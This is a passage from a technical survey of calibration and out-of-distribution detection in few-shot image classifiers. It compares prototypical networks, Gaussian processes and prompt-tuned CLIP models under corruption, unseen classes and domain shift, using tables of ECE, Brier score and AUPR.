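| Prototypical network, 5-shot | 67.6% | 4.1% | 0.832 |
| ProtoMahalanobis, 5-shot | 66.1% | 8.3% | 0.887 |

The ECE is 1.7 times as high with one shot and twice as high with five. NLL gets only slightly worse because the noise setting is tuned to avoid increasing it.

Since NLL is an average over queries, we can calculate how common corruption must be for the method to lower it overall. In the 5-shot test, the method raises NLL by 0.055 on clean queries and lowers it by 0.60 on corrupted ones, so it improves the average if more than about 8% of queries are corrupted, assuming they are spread evenly over the five severities. In the 1-shot test, the threshold is about 10%. On 5-way 5-shot Omniglot, the method raises NLL by 0.007 on clean characters and lowers it by 6.6 on corrupted ones, so the threshold is only about one character in a thousand.

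These comparisons are with the prototypical network only. In the 5-shot test, for example, Reptile has a lower NLL than both of the methods compared when more than half the photographs are corrupted, and a uniform guess is also competitive.

### Noise and blur on both support and query images

The support images were clean in all these tests. Snell and Zemel corrupted both the support and query images at severity 5, using 1,000 tasks per condition, each 5-way and 5-shot. They reported accuracy and the Brier score, which is 0.80 for a uniform guess.

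Snell and Zemel tested twelve methods, including two versions of their own Gaussian process (GP), one trained on the query labels and one on all the labels in an episode. The table shows results for seven of them on miniImageNet. Both GPs in the table are the query-label version. The logistic softmax GP differs from Snell and Zemel's mainly in how it turns logits into probabilities. Feature transfer trains an ordinary classifier and then fits a new final layer to the support set.

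| Method | Clean accuracy | Gaussian noise: accuracy | Brier | Defocus blur: accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and Zemel's GP | 67.1% | 33.3% | 0.760 | 39.0% | 0.780 |
| Logistic softmax GP | 66.0% | 31.8% | 0.768 | 39.5% | 0.737 |
| Prototypical network | 64.1% | 30.0% | 0.781 | 36.9% | 0.737 |
| Deep Kernel Transfer | 62.9% | 27.8% | 0.792 | 38.3% | 0.737 |
| RelationNet | 64.2% | 23.7% | 0.800 | 30.1% | 0.790 |
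| Feature transfer | 60.5% | 22.6% | 0.799 | 33.1% | 0.791 |
| Bayesian MAML (chaser) | 59.2% | 20.4% | 1.118 | 29.9% | 1.121 |

Under severe noise, every method loses around half its accuracy or more. RelationNet and feature transfer are a few points above chance with Brier scores of about 0.80, so their probabilities are nearly uniform. Their predictions are of little use on these images, but their low confidence fits their low accuracy. The chaser variant of Bayesian MAML is no more accurate than chance but still very confident. A classifier with the same accuracy would get the same Brier score if it always reported 71% confidence.

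Snell and Zemel conclude that Bayesian methods tend to be robust because they average over all the hypotheses that fit the support labels. Their Gaussian process supports this under noise, with the highest accuracy and the best Brier score of the twelve. But the two versions of Bayesian MAML have the two worst Brier scores, perhaps partly because Snell and Zemel let the method adapt only its last layer to save time. The training objective also matters a great deal. The logistic softmax GP classifies 31.8% of noisy queries correctly when trained on the query labels and 22.4% when trained on all the labels.

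The ranking changes on blurred images, where Snell and Zemel's own method is second in accuracy but eighth of twelve in Brier score, behind the prototypical network. Its Brier score is 0.780, but would have been 0.755 if every prediction had been given a confidence of 39%, the method's accuracy. The method must therefore be miscalibrated on blurred photographs, although it is well calibrated on clean ones. Snell and Zemel's summary that it is among the best in all settings is true here of its accuracy but not of its probabilities.

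The results on birds from the CUB dataset were similar. Under noise, their method beat the prototypical network in accuracy (33.0% against 32.3%) and Brier score (0.771 against 0.778). Under blur it was still more accurate (49.4% against 46.8%), but the prototypical network had the better Brier score (0.676 against 0.695). When the networks were trained on miniImageNet and tested on noisy birds, the logistic softmax GP had the highest accuracy (34.7%) and the best Brier score (0.754). On blurred birds in the same setting, Deep Kernel Transfer did best on both measures (45.2% and 0.703). Impulse noise gave nearly the same results as Gaussian noise throughout.

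The prototypical network does surprisingly well here compared with MiniImageNet-C. Under severe noise its Brier score is 0.781, slightly better than the 0.788 it would get by always reporting its own accuracy as its confidence. On MiniImageNet-C it is right on 36% of corrupted queries with a confidence of perhaps 69%, and a constant confidence at that level would give a Brier score of about 0.90. It probably does better here because, as in the earlier fog example, the prototypes move with the queries when the support images have the same corruption. The two papers used separately trained networks and different mixtures of corruptions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that labelling a few new images under the new conditions improves confidence as well as accuracy.

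It is still unknown how confidence changes when the support set and the queries have different corruptions. Bennequin and colleagues report only accuracy for that case. In 5-shot episodes on their corrupted version of CIFAR-100, the prototypical network classified 42.8% of queries correctly, and their own method, which shifts the support features towards the queries, classified 49.7%. Their method reached 88.5% when both sets shared one corruption. If confidence falls as little under different corruptions as it did on MiniImageNet-C, these classifiers are badly overconfident.

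### Few-shot results from 2025 and 2026

We found no few-shot paper from 2025 or 2026 that reports ECE, NLL or AUPR on corrupted images. Recent few-shot papers that test on corrupted images focus on accuracy. The figures above come from work first released in 2020 and 2021, which used four-layer networks that few people would choose today.

*ANROT-HELANet* (Lee, Dam and colleagues, 2025) trains a few-shot network on images with added Gaussian noise and on adversarial images. It reports that the network withstands Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.30. Because the network was trained on this kind of noise, the result doesn't show how it would perform on corruptions absent from training.

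*Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* uses a much stronger network, a frozen vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. It compares a plain prototypical network with a method that adjusts the prototypes to each query, on satellite images with changes in brightness and contrast, Gaussian noise, or both. As in Snell and Zemel's test, the corruption affects both the support set and the queries. With both kinds of corruption, the adjusted prototypes were 0.26 points less accurate at severity 3 but 0.75 points more accurate at severity 4 and 1.02 points more accurate at severity 5. The direction of the difference was the same in all five training runs at the two highest severities. With changes in brightness and contrast alone, the plain prototypes were usually as accurate as the adjusted ones or more accurate. These differences in accuracy are small, and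 the results don't show whether either method's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

Recent studies of ordinary classifiers suggest that better networks don't remove the problem. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested pretrained encoders on medical images and found that corruption can make the probabilities unreliable while the ranking of the classes stays useful. With one encoder on retinal photographs, ECE rose by 12.8 points on average and by 41.8 points in the worst case. On chest X-rays, no increase exceeded 3.8 points. Across 43 combinations of encoder, dataset and corruption, the loss of calibration and the loss of discrimination had a correlation of only 0.63, so measuring one is not a reliable substitute for measuring the other.

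The severity and type of corruption also matter. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, calibration error on CIFAR-100-C rose steadily with severity for every method tested, including the paper's own. *Beyond Accuracy* tested satellite encoders and found that motion blur harmed accuracy and calibration only mildly, while cloud and sensor noise harmed both severely. Under sensor noise, the encoders' accuracy ranking had almost no relation to their ranking on clean images (rank correlation 0.05 at severity 3 and −0.13 at severity 5), and their calibration ranking wasn't preserved either. If few-shot classifiers built on such encoders behave the same way, a ranking from clean episodes won't show which to trust on corrupted images.

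## Results on queries from unseen classes

A query from an unseen class has no correct label among the classes in the support set, so the only useful thing a classifier can do is flag it. A blurred photograph of a pug, by contrast, still has a correct label if the support set contains pugs.

### A boundary that moves with every episode

*Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment* (2025) defines the task as a support set plus two query sets, one from the support classes and one from other classes. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026), which applies the task to videos of human actions, draws the unseen queries from all test classes outside the support set. MiniImageNet has 20 test classes, so a 5-way episode leaves out 15, and each class is unseen in three out of four episodes on average.

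Ordinary OOD detection is a poor guide to how few-shot classifiers handle queries from unseen classes. An ordinary detector can learn what familiar inputs look like from thousands of images, and the definition of "familiar" stays fixed. In few-shot evaluation, that definition changes with each episode and has to come from a handful of images. Queries from the episode's classes and from unseen classes also come from the same dataset, so resolution, background and style don't separate them.

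Kvinge and colleagues credit the first statement of the task to a 2019 paper by Wang, Vicol and colleagues, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Few-Shot Classification*, which called such queries "out-of-episode". Kvinge and colleagues prefer "out-of-support", and many later papers use "few-shot open-set recognition". Wang's workshop talk *Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) also addressed the task. For a similar task in text classification, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2019) adapted a prototypical network to detect texts from outside the known domain in *Out-of-Domain Detection for Low-Resource Text Classification Tasks*. Snell and Zemel proposed out-of-episode detection as one of their uncertainty benchmarks.

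### A reference point for everything else

The simplest OOD score for a prototypical network is the distance from the query to the nearest prototype. GROOS, a method by Kvinge and colleagues, adds a generic point at the origin of the feature space to represent the whole dataset rather than any one class. It applies a softmax to the query's negative distances to the prototypes and the generic point, and uses the generic point's probability as the OOD score.

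Suppose a query is at distance 1 from its own class's prototype, 2 from the generic point and 3 from every other prototype. In a two-class episode that includes its class, the generic point gets a probability of

exp(−2) / (exp(−1) + exp(−2) + exp(−3)) = 0.24

In an episode with two other classes, it gets

exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + 2 exp(−3)) = 0.58

The query's features are the same in both cases, but its score rises when its class is missing.

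For this to work reliably, every query must be closest to its own prototype and second closest to the generic point. Some arrangements make that impossible. For example, if the generic point is at 1 on a line and two prototypes are at 0 and −1, no query from the class at −1 can meet both conditions, because any point closer to −1 than to 0 is also closer to 0 than to 1. Training therefore has to spread the classes around the generic point, and Kvinge and colleagues saw such a radial pattern when they plotted a low-dimensional feature space.

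They tested five scores on 1,000 5-way 5-shot episodes, with half the queries from unseen classes, so a random ranking would have an AUPR of about 50%. The "learned boundary" is a small network that scores each pair of query and prototype. It and the nearest-prototype score come from Wang and colleagues' 2019 paper. The "constant distance" replaces the distance to the generic point with a fixed number. The "centred" version of GROOS moves the generic point to the average of all the support and query features. The first three columns of AUPRs are for a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, and the last is for a network with four convolutional layers.

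| Score | CIFAR-100 | Birds (CUB) | Omniglot | CIFAR-100, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototype | 88.4% | 89.0% | 99.4% | 66.9% |
| Learned boundary | 83.2% | 85.8% | 99.2% | 75.2% |
| Constant distance | 87.2% | 88.8% | 98.9% | 67.7% |
| GROOS | 90.1% | 90.9% | 99.6% | 74.2% |
| Centred GROOS | 88.9% | 89.6% | 99.5% | 70.4% |

With the large network, the generic point improves on the nearest-prototype score by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100. The nearest-prototype score does 21.5 points worse with the small network, so the choice of network matters far more than the choice of score. The network also changes the ranking, since the learned boundary is the worst score on CIFAR-100 with the large network and the best with the small one.

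The ImageNet weights probably help a lot. ImageNet's classes include many birds, mammals and household objects, so the large network had most likely already learned features for many of the "unseen" classes.

### Easy characters and hard photographs

The size of the network also helps to explain the much weaker results of Willette and colleagues on photographs. They used four-layer networks and the energy score, which in a prototypical network ranks queries almost as the nearest-prototype distance does. These are their AUPRs for unseen classes:

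| Method | Omniglot, 5-way 5-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | MiniImageNet, 1-shot | MiniImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 85.6% | 62.2% | 50.8% | 54.4% |
| Reptile | 83.1% | 59.1% | 51.7% | 54.2% |
| Prototypical network | 99.4% | 99.0% | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| ProtoDDU | 48.2% | 49.6% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| ProtoSNGP | 99.4% | 98.9% | 62.1% | 68.7% |
| ProtoMahalanobis | 99.4% | 99.0% | 60.7% | 60.2% |

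The prototypical network is nearly perfect on characters but scores only about 60% on photographs. Kvinge and colleagues found a similar gap with their four-layer network, whose nearest-prototype score had an AUPR of 95.9% on Omniglot and 64.5% on birds. Even a small network can learn features that group each new Omniglot character into a tight cluster, but on photographs the clusters of different classes overlap, and the features of an unseen class are often close to those of known ones.

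More examples per class improve the classifier's accuracy on known classes but not its detection of queries from unseen ones. Going from one to five examples per class raises the prototypical network's accuracy on miniImageNet from 48.6% to 67.6%, but its AUPR falls slightly.

A method that detects corrupted images well doesn't necessarily detect new classes well. In 5-shot episodes, Reptile had the best AUPR on corrupted photographs, 74.9%, but its AUPR on unseen classes was 54.2%. That is close to chance if half the queries are from unseen classes, but Willette and colleagues don't report the proportion.

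### Datasets unlike the training data

Kvinge and colleagues also trained the ResNet-18 on part of ImageNet and tested it on other datasets. The episodes had the same form, but this time the support classes were also new to the model.

| Score (AUPR) | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Omniglot | Aircraft | Textures | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototype | 95.0% | 79.4% | 86.3% | 59.3% | 73.8% | 95.5% |
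| GROOS | 95.5% | 72.1% | 75.7% | 54.3% | 71.1% | 92.1% |
| Centred GROOS | 94.7% | 79.8% | 82.1% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 96.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the nearest-prototype score is 9 points lower than when the network trained on other CIFAR-100 classes, and GROOS is 18 points lower. GROOS drops more because training arranged ImageNet's classes around the origin, and aircraft or handwritten characters may not surround the same point. Centring corrects for this and leads on four of the five new datasets, but the plain distance is still better on Omniglot, which probably differs most from ImageNet.

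Centred GROOS is a transductive method, since its reference point is an average that depends on all the queries in the episode. In this test, half of the queries came from unseen classes. If almost all of them came from known classes, the average would move towards those classes, and the method might work less well.

No score does well on aircraft, where different models of plane look much alike. The larger ResNet-50 didn't help, and its best AUPR was 58.7%. Fruit is easy even for the four-layer network, which reached an AUPR of 96.0% with the nearest-prototype score. Difficulty therefore depends on how similar a dataset's classes are to one another as well as on how far the dataset is from the training data.

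### Why an estimated covariance fails

Many OOD methods for ordinary classifiers rely on statistics that a support set is too small to provide. Mehta, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *HyperMix*, tested several of them on 400 episodes, each with 10 known and 10 unseen queries. One of their datasets was CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100. These AUROCs are for 5-way 5-shot episodes, and all five scores use the same trained classifier:

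| Score | AUROC on CIFAR-FS | AUROC on miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 78.4% | 72.7% |
| ODIN (softmax with a temperature and altered inputs) | 78.7% | 72.9% |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 69.7% | 62.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.7% | 61.0% |
| pNML (based on an estimate of generalisation error) | 60.4% | 56.3% |

With plentiful data, the Mahalanobis distance performs much better than the softmax score, but in this few-shot setting it is almost 15 points worse on CIFAR-FS. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to a degenerate covariance matrix. They pool the five classes and estimate a single covariance matrix from 25 support images. Once each class's mean is subtracted, those images can vary in at most 20 directions. The network's last layer has 640 features, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 620 directions.

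The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so a program has to either ignore directions in which the support images have zero variance or assign those directions a small variance. If it ignores them, it discards most of the information about the query. If it assigns them a variance of 0.0001, an offset of 0.1 in one direction adds 100 to the squared distance. Familiar queries also differ slightly from the support images in these directions, so they get huge distances too.

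Mehta and colleagues confirmed the degeneracy by comparing the matrix's singular values, which measure its spread in each direction, for few and many examples. The way they combined scores from the network's layers may also have contributed to the low score. The original method fits a weighting of the layers on validation data, but this overfitted, so they took the largest score from any layer instead. With ten examples per class, the AUROC on CIFAR-FS rose only to 67.5%, still 14 points below that of the softmax score.

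ProtoDDU also estimates covariances from the support set, with a learned diagonal matrix added to stabilise them, and it too detects unseen classes poorly. In 5-way 5-shot episodes on Omniglot, it classifies 99.7% of queries correctly, but its AUPR for unseen characters is 48.2%. ProtoSNGP also estimates a covariance, but it has the best AUPR on miniImageNet. In the toy experiments of Willette and colleagues, its covariance stayed close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the Mahalanobis distance behave much like Euclidean distance. ProtoMahalanobis, which predicts the covariance with a trained network, avoids ProtoDDU's failure but detects unseen classes no better than plain prototypes.

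These studies don't compare the nearest-prototype distance with the softmax probability, since Mehta and colleagues didn't test the former and Kvinge and colleagues didn't test the latter. However, Kvinge and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues, which found that the softmax score performed poorly on this task in a prototypical network. That finding favours the distance.

### Training on the classes an episode leaves out

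*Few-Shot Generalized Category Discovery With Retrieval-Guided Decision Boundary Enhancement* (2025) sorts methods designed for this task into three groups. The first group uses a training loss that makes the classifier less certain about unseen classes. The second compares how features change under a transformation. The third predicts "negative prototypes", which represent whatever lies outside the known classes.

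HyperMix takes the first approach. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another one. The hypernetwork turns each support image's features into classifier weights and averages them within each class. HyperMix adds two kinds of blended image to meta-training:

- **Blended support images.** An image that is 70% pug and 30% Newfoundland contributes to the weights of both classes in those proportions.
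- **Blended queries.** The method mixes a known query with an image from a training class outside the episode. The target for the outside part is a uniform guess. For an equal mix in a 5-way episode, the target is 0.6 for the known class and 0.1 for each of the others.

The second kind needs no extra dataset, because every training episode leaves most of the training classes unused. HyperMix raised the AUROC of the softmax score from 78.4% to 82.4% on CIFAR-FS and from 72.7% to 75.0% on miniImageNet. It also raised accuracy on known classes by more than 2 points on both datasets.

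Most of HyperMix's gain on CIFAR-FS is possible without blending. Outlier exposure, an older method that trains for uniform probabilities on unfamiliar images, reached an AUROC of 81.7% when Mehta and colleagues gave it images from the unused classes. On miniImageNet it reached 73.8%, a gain about half as large as HyperMix's. The same training made a prototypical network worse, lowering its AUROC on CIFAR-FS from 75.4% to 73.1%.

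An AUROC of 82.4% is still far from reliable detection. A HyperMix threshold that correctly identifies 90% of one kind of query misidentifies 54% of the other kind.

### Wrong labels in the support set

Mehta and colleagues also replaced some of each class's support images with images from one outside class, while keeping the original label. A support set for pugs might then contain a few Labradors. The AUROCs on CIFAR-FS appear to come from 10-shot episodes, so they aren't comparable with the 5-shot results above.

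| Wrong support images | Softmax probability | HyperMix | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.9% | 81.9% | 63.5% |
| 20% | 77.4% | 79.7% | 60.3% |
| 30% | 72.2% | 74.9% | 57.4% |
| 40% | 63.9% | 66.4% | 54.8% |

HyperMix stays 2 to 3 points ahead of the plain softmax score, but it is not noticeably more robust to wrong labels. As the share of wrong support labels rises from 10% to 40%, HyperMix loses 15.6 points and the softmax score loses 16.1. For a user, checking the labels of a few dozen support images could help more than switching to HyperMix.

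### Calibration error when no answer is right

Willette and colleagues also report ECE for unseen-class queries, and give 17.2% for ProtoMahalanobis on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet episodes. They must have counted some answers as right, because a 5-way classifier's ECE would be at least 20% if every answer counted as wrong.

In the toy experiments, the highest ECE on random noise was 49.4% with two classes and 84.5% with ten. These figures suggest that answers were counted as right at the rate of chance. A classifier that is almost certain about noise would then have a maximum ECE of 50% with two classes and 90% with ten, but its ECE would be near 100% if all its answers counted as wrong. Answers would be counted as right at the rate of chance if the program gave each unfamiliar query an arbitrary label from 1 to N, because the label would match the prediction one time in N.

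On this reading, accuracy is 1/N at every confidence level. Confidence is never below 1/N, so all the gaps point in the same direction and add up to

ECE = average confidence − 1/N

The score therefore measures how far confidence exceeds that of a uniform guess. It is zero for a classifier that always guesses uniformly and 80% for a 5-way classifier that is always certain. Adding 1/N to the published figures gives the average confidence on unseen-class queries:

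| Test | Prototypical network: ECE | Average confidence | ProtoMahalanobis: ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way 5-shot | 68.5% | 88.5% | 34.0% | 54.0% |
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 67.6% | 87.6% | 40.5% | 60.5% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 77.6% | 82.6% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 72.1% | 77.1% | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| MiniImageNet, 1-shot | 33.2% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 37.2% |
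| MiniImageNet, 5-shot | 47.1% | 67.1% | 32.2% | 52.2% |

The prototypical network is less confident on all photographs, so the lower ECEs there don't mean that it recognises unseen classes better. In 5-shot episodes, it is on average about as confident on unseen classes, where no label is correct, as on known ones. Its average confidence is 67% on unseen classes, and its accuracy and ECE imply an average between 63% and 72% on known classes.

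ProtoMahalanobis does much better on characters, where its average confidence falls from at least 98% on known classes to 54% on unseen ones. The evidence is weaker on photographs. Its ECE on unseen classes in 5-shot episodes is 15 points lower than the prototypical network's, but up to 14 of those points could come from lower confidence on all photographs, including those of known classes.

The prototypical network's confidence on unseen characters averages 88.5%, so at least 42% of them must get a confidence above 0.8, the level at which the user in the first section accepts an answer. As with corrupted characters, a threshold on the energy could catch most of these wrong answers, since its AUPR here is 99.4%. With a network this small, the same threshold check would catch far fewer unseen classes in photographs, where the AUPR is 59.6%.

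## Results on new domains and with pretrained models

In the tests on new domains, every query has a right answer, unlike in the tests on unseen classes, but the network learned its features from a different kind of image.

### From miniImageNet to birds

Ke and colleagues list results for classifiers meta-trained on miniImageNet and tested on 5-way 5-shot episodes of bird images from CUB. The classifiers use four-layer networks, and most of the calibration figures come from Snell and Zemel's 2020 experiments, so the results are for small networks of that period. The table gives accuracy, ECE and MCE (the largest gap in any bin) in percent, first on miniImageNet and then on CUB. Baseline++ trains an ordinary classifier and then fits a new final layer to the support set.

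| Method | Accuracy | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 64.1 → 52.2 | 3.5 → 0.9 | 5.0 → 2.5 |
| Matching network | 62.7 → 50.7 | 1.9 → 3.0 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Bayesian MAML | 62.6 → 51.4 | 2.7 → 4.8 | 4.9 → 7.7 |
| Bayesian MAML (chaser) | 59.2 → 51.5 | 1.0 → 6.6 | 7.1 → 26.0 |
| Snell and Zemel's GP | 67.1 → 57.2 | 0.8 → 2.0 | 1.6 → 3.2 |
| Ke and colleagues' GP | 63.8 → 55.7 | 0.9 → 0.7 | 1.5 → 2.0 |
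| Baseline++ | 66.2 → 57.3 | 39.5 → 31.5 | 59.8 → 53.7 |

The drop in accuracy is a poor predictor of the loss of calibration. Bayesian MAML loses 11 points of accuracy and its ECE rises by about 2 points, while the chaser variant loses only 8 points but its ECE rises by almost 6. If all of the chaser's calibration error on birds is overconfidence, its average confidence is about 58%, barely lower than the 59% on miniImageNet.

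The prototypical network's average confidence does fall, and given its accuracy and ECE, the drop must be at least 7.5 points. The same method stayed far too confident on corrupted photographs with a clean support set. The difference is probably because the bird prototypes also come from the new domain. If the network can't tell bird species apart well, their prototypes lie close together, a query is about equally far from each, and confidence drops.

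Baseline++ has the highest accuracy on birds (57.3%), almost the same as Snell and Zemel's Gaussian process (57.2%), but Baseline++'s ECE is about 16 times as high. On miniImageNet, its ECE is larger than its error rate, so overconfidence alone can't explain it. If all of the calibration error comes from underconfidence, its average confidence is about 27% on miniImageNet and 26% on birds. In that case, its ECE is lower on birds only because its accuracy falls closer to its confidence, which barely changes. Four more of the 14 methods in the full comparison have ECEs above 20% in both tests, and all four also seem to have lower ECEs on birds than on miniImageNet.

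Errors this large are odd, because Ke and colleagues say they first tuned a temperature on validation data, which should remove most uniform underconfidence. The fit may have failed for these methods. It's also unclear whether the validation episodes contained miniImageNet classes or birds. If they contained birds, the temperature was adapted to the new domain, and a user without labelled birds for validation would get worse calibration than the table shows.

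### Few-shot learning without meta-training

Few people would now train a four-layer network from scratch for such a task. It's more common to start from a large pretrained model such as CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector v with the text vector t of a phrase such as "a photo of a pug" for every class. The logit for class k is

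zₖ = τ cos(v, tₖ)

where τ is a fixed scale, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The text vectors work like the prototypes of a prototypical network, except that they need no support images. Using CLIP in this way, without labelled examples, is called zero-shot classification.

Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task by replacing the words "a photo of a" with a few learned vectors. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors on the labelled examples while the rest of the model stays fixed. CoOp, an early method, learns one set of vectors for all classes, while MaPLe learns prompts for both the text and the image network.

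This is few-shot learning without episodes or meta-training, and it involves many more classes than the usual episode. A typical experiment uses 16 examples per class, or 80 images for five classes of satellite image but 8,000 for 500 ImageNet classes.

### Calibration on altered versions of ImageNet

Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, tuned CLIP with 16 examples per class and tested it on ImageNet and four variants. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, and ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions. The image network is a ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer. M-PFT and TCPT are two ways of changing MaPLe's training to improve calibration. These are the ECEs in percent:

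| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of all five | Average of variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 1.51 | 2.43 | 4.88 | 8.34 | 2.42 | 3.92 | 4.52 |
| MaPLe | 2.27 | 3.14 | 3.94 | 2.52 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 3.19 |
| MaPLe with TCPT | 2.39 | 3.09 | 3.91 | 2.21 | 2.05 | 2.73 | 2.82 |
| MaPLe with M-PFT | 2.06 | 1.52 | 2.02 | 2.45 | 2.13 | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Ahamed and colleagues report the average of all five, which includes ordinary ImageNet. As with severity 0 in the corruption tests, this includes unshifted images in a score meant to measure performance under shift.

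Ordinary prompt tuning with MaPLe gives a higher ECE than untuned CLIP on three of the five datasets. MaPLe's average ECE is lower (3.00% against 3.92%) only because of ImageNet-A. Without that dataset, MaPLe averages 3.12% and CLIP 2.81%.

The comparison also looks least reliable on ImageNet-A. MaPLe's accuracy there is 68.3% and CLIP's is 47.8%, a gain more than twice as large as on any other dataset. Ahamed and colleagues report separate results for the classes used in tuning and for new ones, but the two sets of results are almost identical on the four variants, so it is unclear which classes each model had to choose among. If CLIP had to choose among more classes than MaPLe, its scores aren't comparable with the others.

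The comparison among the three tuned models doesn't depend on CLIP's scores. M-PFT has a clear advantage over plain MaPLe on new photographs and sketches, a smaller one on artistic renditions, and almost none on ImageNet-A. On sketches it also raises accuracy, from 53.4% to 58.8%.

### Classes used in tuning and new classes

Because CLIP needs only a class's name, researchers can also tune its prompt on half of a dataset's classes and test it on the other half, which isn't possible with a prototypical network. Unlike the unseen classes in the last section, these new classes have a right answer, and the model receives their names at test time.

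Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, introduced TCPT and ran this test on 11 datasets, again with 16 examples per class and a ViT-B/16. These are the average ECEs:

| Method | Classes used in tuning | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 3.58% | 4.43% |
| CoOp | 6.35% | 12.45% |
| CoOp, temperature scaling | 2.96% | 9.45% |
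| CoOp with TCPT | 2.93% | 4.79% |
| MaPLe | 3.19% | 5.76% |
| MaPLe, temperature scaling | 2.89% | 7.28% |
| MaPLe with TCPT | 2.78% | 4.23% |

On new classes, CoOp is less accurate than untuned CLIP (68.3% against 74.3%) and worse calibrated, with almost three times the ECE.

Sharifdeen and colleagues found that tuned models tend to be underconfident on the classes used in tuning and overconfident on new ones. A single temperature can't correct both errors. Suppose a model has 75% confidence and 80% accuracy on the tuning classes, and 78% confidence and 70% accuracy on the new ones. A temperature below 1 that raises both confidences by 5 points removes the first gap but widens the second from 8 points to 13. Temperature scaling likewise lowers MaPLe's ECE on the tuning classes and raises it on the new ones.

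With CoOp, temperature scaling lowers both ECEs, which would make sense if CoOp were overconfident on both groups on some datasets. But CoOp's average accuracy on the classes used in tuning is 81.0% without temperature scaling and 83.1% with it, and on flowers the difference is almost 8 points. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so the two rows must come from separate training runs, and part of the difference in ECE may not be due to temperature.

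ECE also varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. CoOp's ECE on new classes is 1.7% for cat and dog breeds, 11.9% for satellite images and 30.4% for aircraft models. Its accuracy on new aircraft models is only 24.8%. Underconfidence can't add more to ECE than the accuracy, so at least part of the 30.4% comes from overconfidence. If all of it does, the average confidence is 55%, more than twice the accuracy.

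### Two causes for two errors

Ahamed and colleagues explain the two errors by the angles between text vectors. Consider two classes, j and k, whose text vectors have length 1 and are an angle θ apart. For any image, the probabilities of the two classes satisfy

|ln(pⱼ / pₖ)| ≤ 2τ sin(θ/2)

If tuning pushes the text vectors together, θ shrinks and the model can no longer assign a much higher probability to one class than the other, however clear the image is. This makes the model underconfident on the classes used in tuning.

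However, this limit restricts confidence only for classes with nearly identical text vectors. With a scale of τ = 100, text vectors 1 degree apart allow a probability ratio of 5.7 to 1, while vectors 10 degrees apart allow more than 30 million to 1. More generally, halving the distance between two text vectors along the same line halves the difference between their logits for every image.

Overconfidence on new classes also arises because training adjusts the learned vectors using only images of the tuning classes. At test time, the same learned vectors precede the names of the new classes and shift their text vectors too, although training included no images of these classes to correct the shift. Turning a text vector by an angle θ can change the logit of its class by up to 2τ sin(θ/2). At τ = 100, a turn of one degree can change the odds between two classes almost sixfold.

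M-PFT has a separate remedy for each error. One part of its training objective pushes each text vector away from its nearest neighbour, and the other pulls each one back towards its position in untuned CLIP. Ahamed and colleagues tested the parts separately with MaPLe on ten datasets:

| Training objective | ECE, classes used in tuning | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.29% | 6.18% |
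| Pushing apart only | 2.49% | 6.80% |
| Pulling back only | 3.25% | 4.28% |
| Both | 2.80% | 4.08% |

Each part mainly reduces the error it was designed for, which is good evidence that the two errors have different causes. Pushing apart on its own also lowers accuracy on new classes from 75.6% to 72.1%.

TCPT has a similar design, with two penalties. One favours large, even gaps between the true class's logit and the next largest, and the other keeps the mean and spread of the text vectors close to those of untuned CLIP. Sharifdeen and colleagues report that the first penalty alone lowers MaPLe's ECE on new classes to 5.09%, but their results on the ten datasets average 6.15%, exactly the same as plain MaPLe's. The 6.15% average fits the explanation better, since separating the training classes shouldn't improve calibration on new ones.

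The two papers aren't fully independent evidence, because they share their last author, Muhammad Haris Khan, and list the same results for plain CoOp on the ten datasets they have in common. Their methods perform similarly. Averaged over nine ways of tuning CLIP, TCPT has lower ECE on the classes used in tuning (3.73% against 3.85%), while M-PFT has lower ECE on new classes (3.86% against 4.21%). For one of the tuning methods, ECE on a single dataset had a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 0.4 points across training runs.

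In tests with 4 to 32 examples per class, ordinary prompt tuning had a higher ECE on the tuning classes when there were few examples, and on new classes when there were many. Ahamed and colleagues expect M-PFT's advantage to shrink with only one example per class or a very large change of domain.

A more accurate pretrained model doesn't always improve calibration. Within the CLIP family, CoOp's accuracy on new classes rises from 59.6% with a ResNet-50 to 69.3% with a ViT-B/16, but its ECE rises too, from 9.4% to 12.6%. SigLIP, a different pretrained model, is more accurate (76.2%) and better calibrated (6.9% ECE).

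### Adapting to test images without labels

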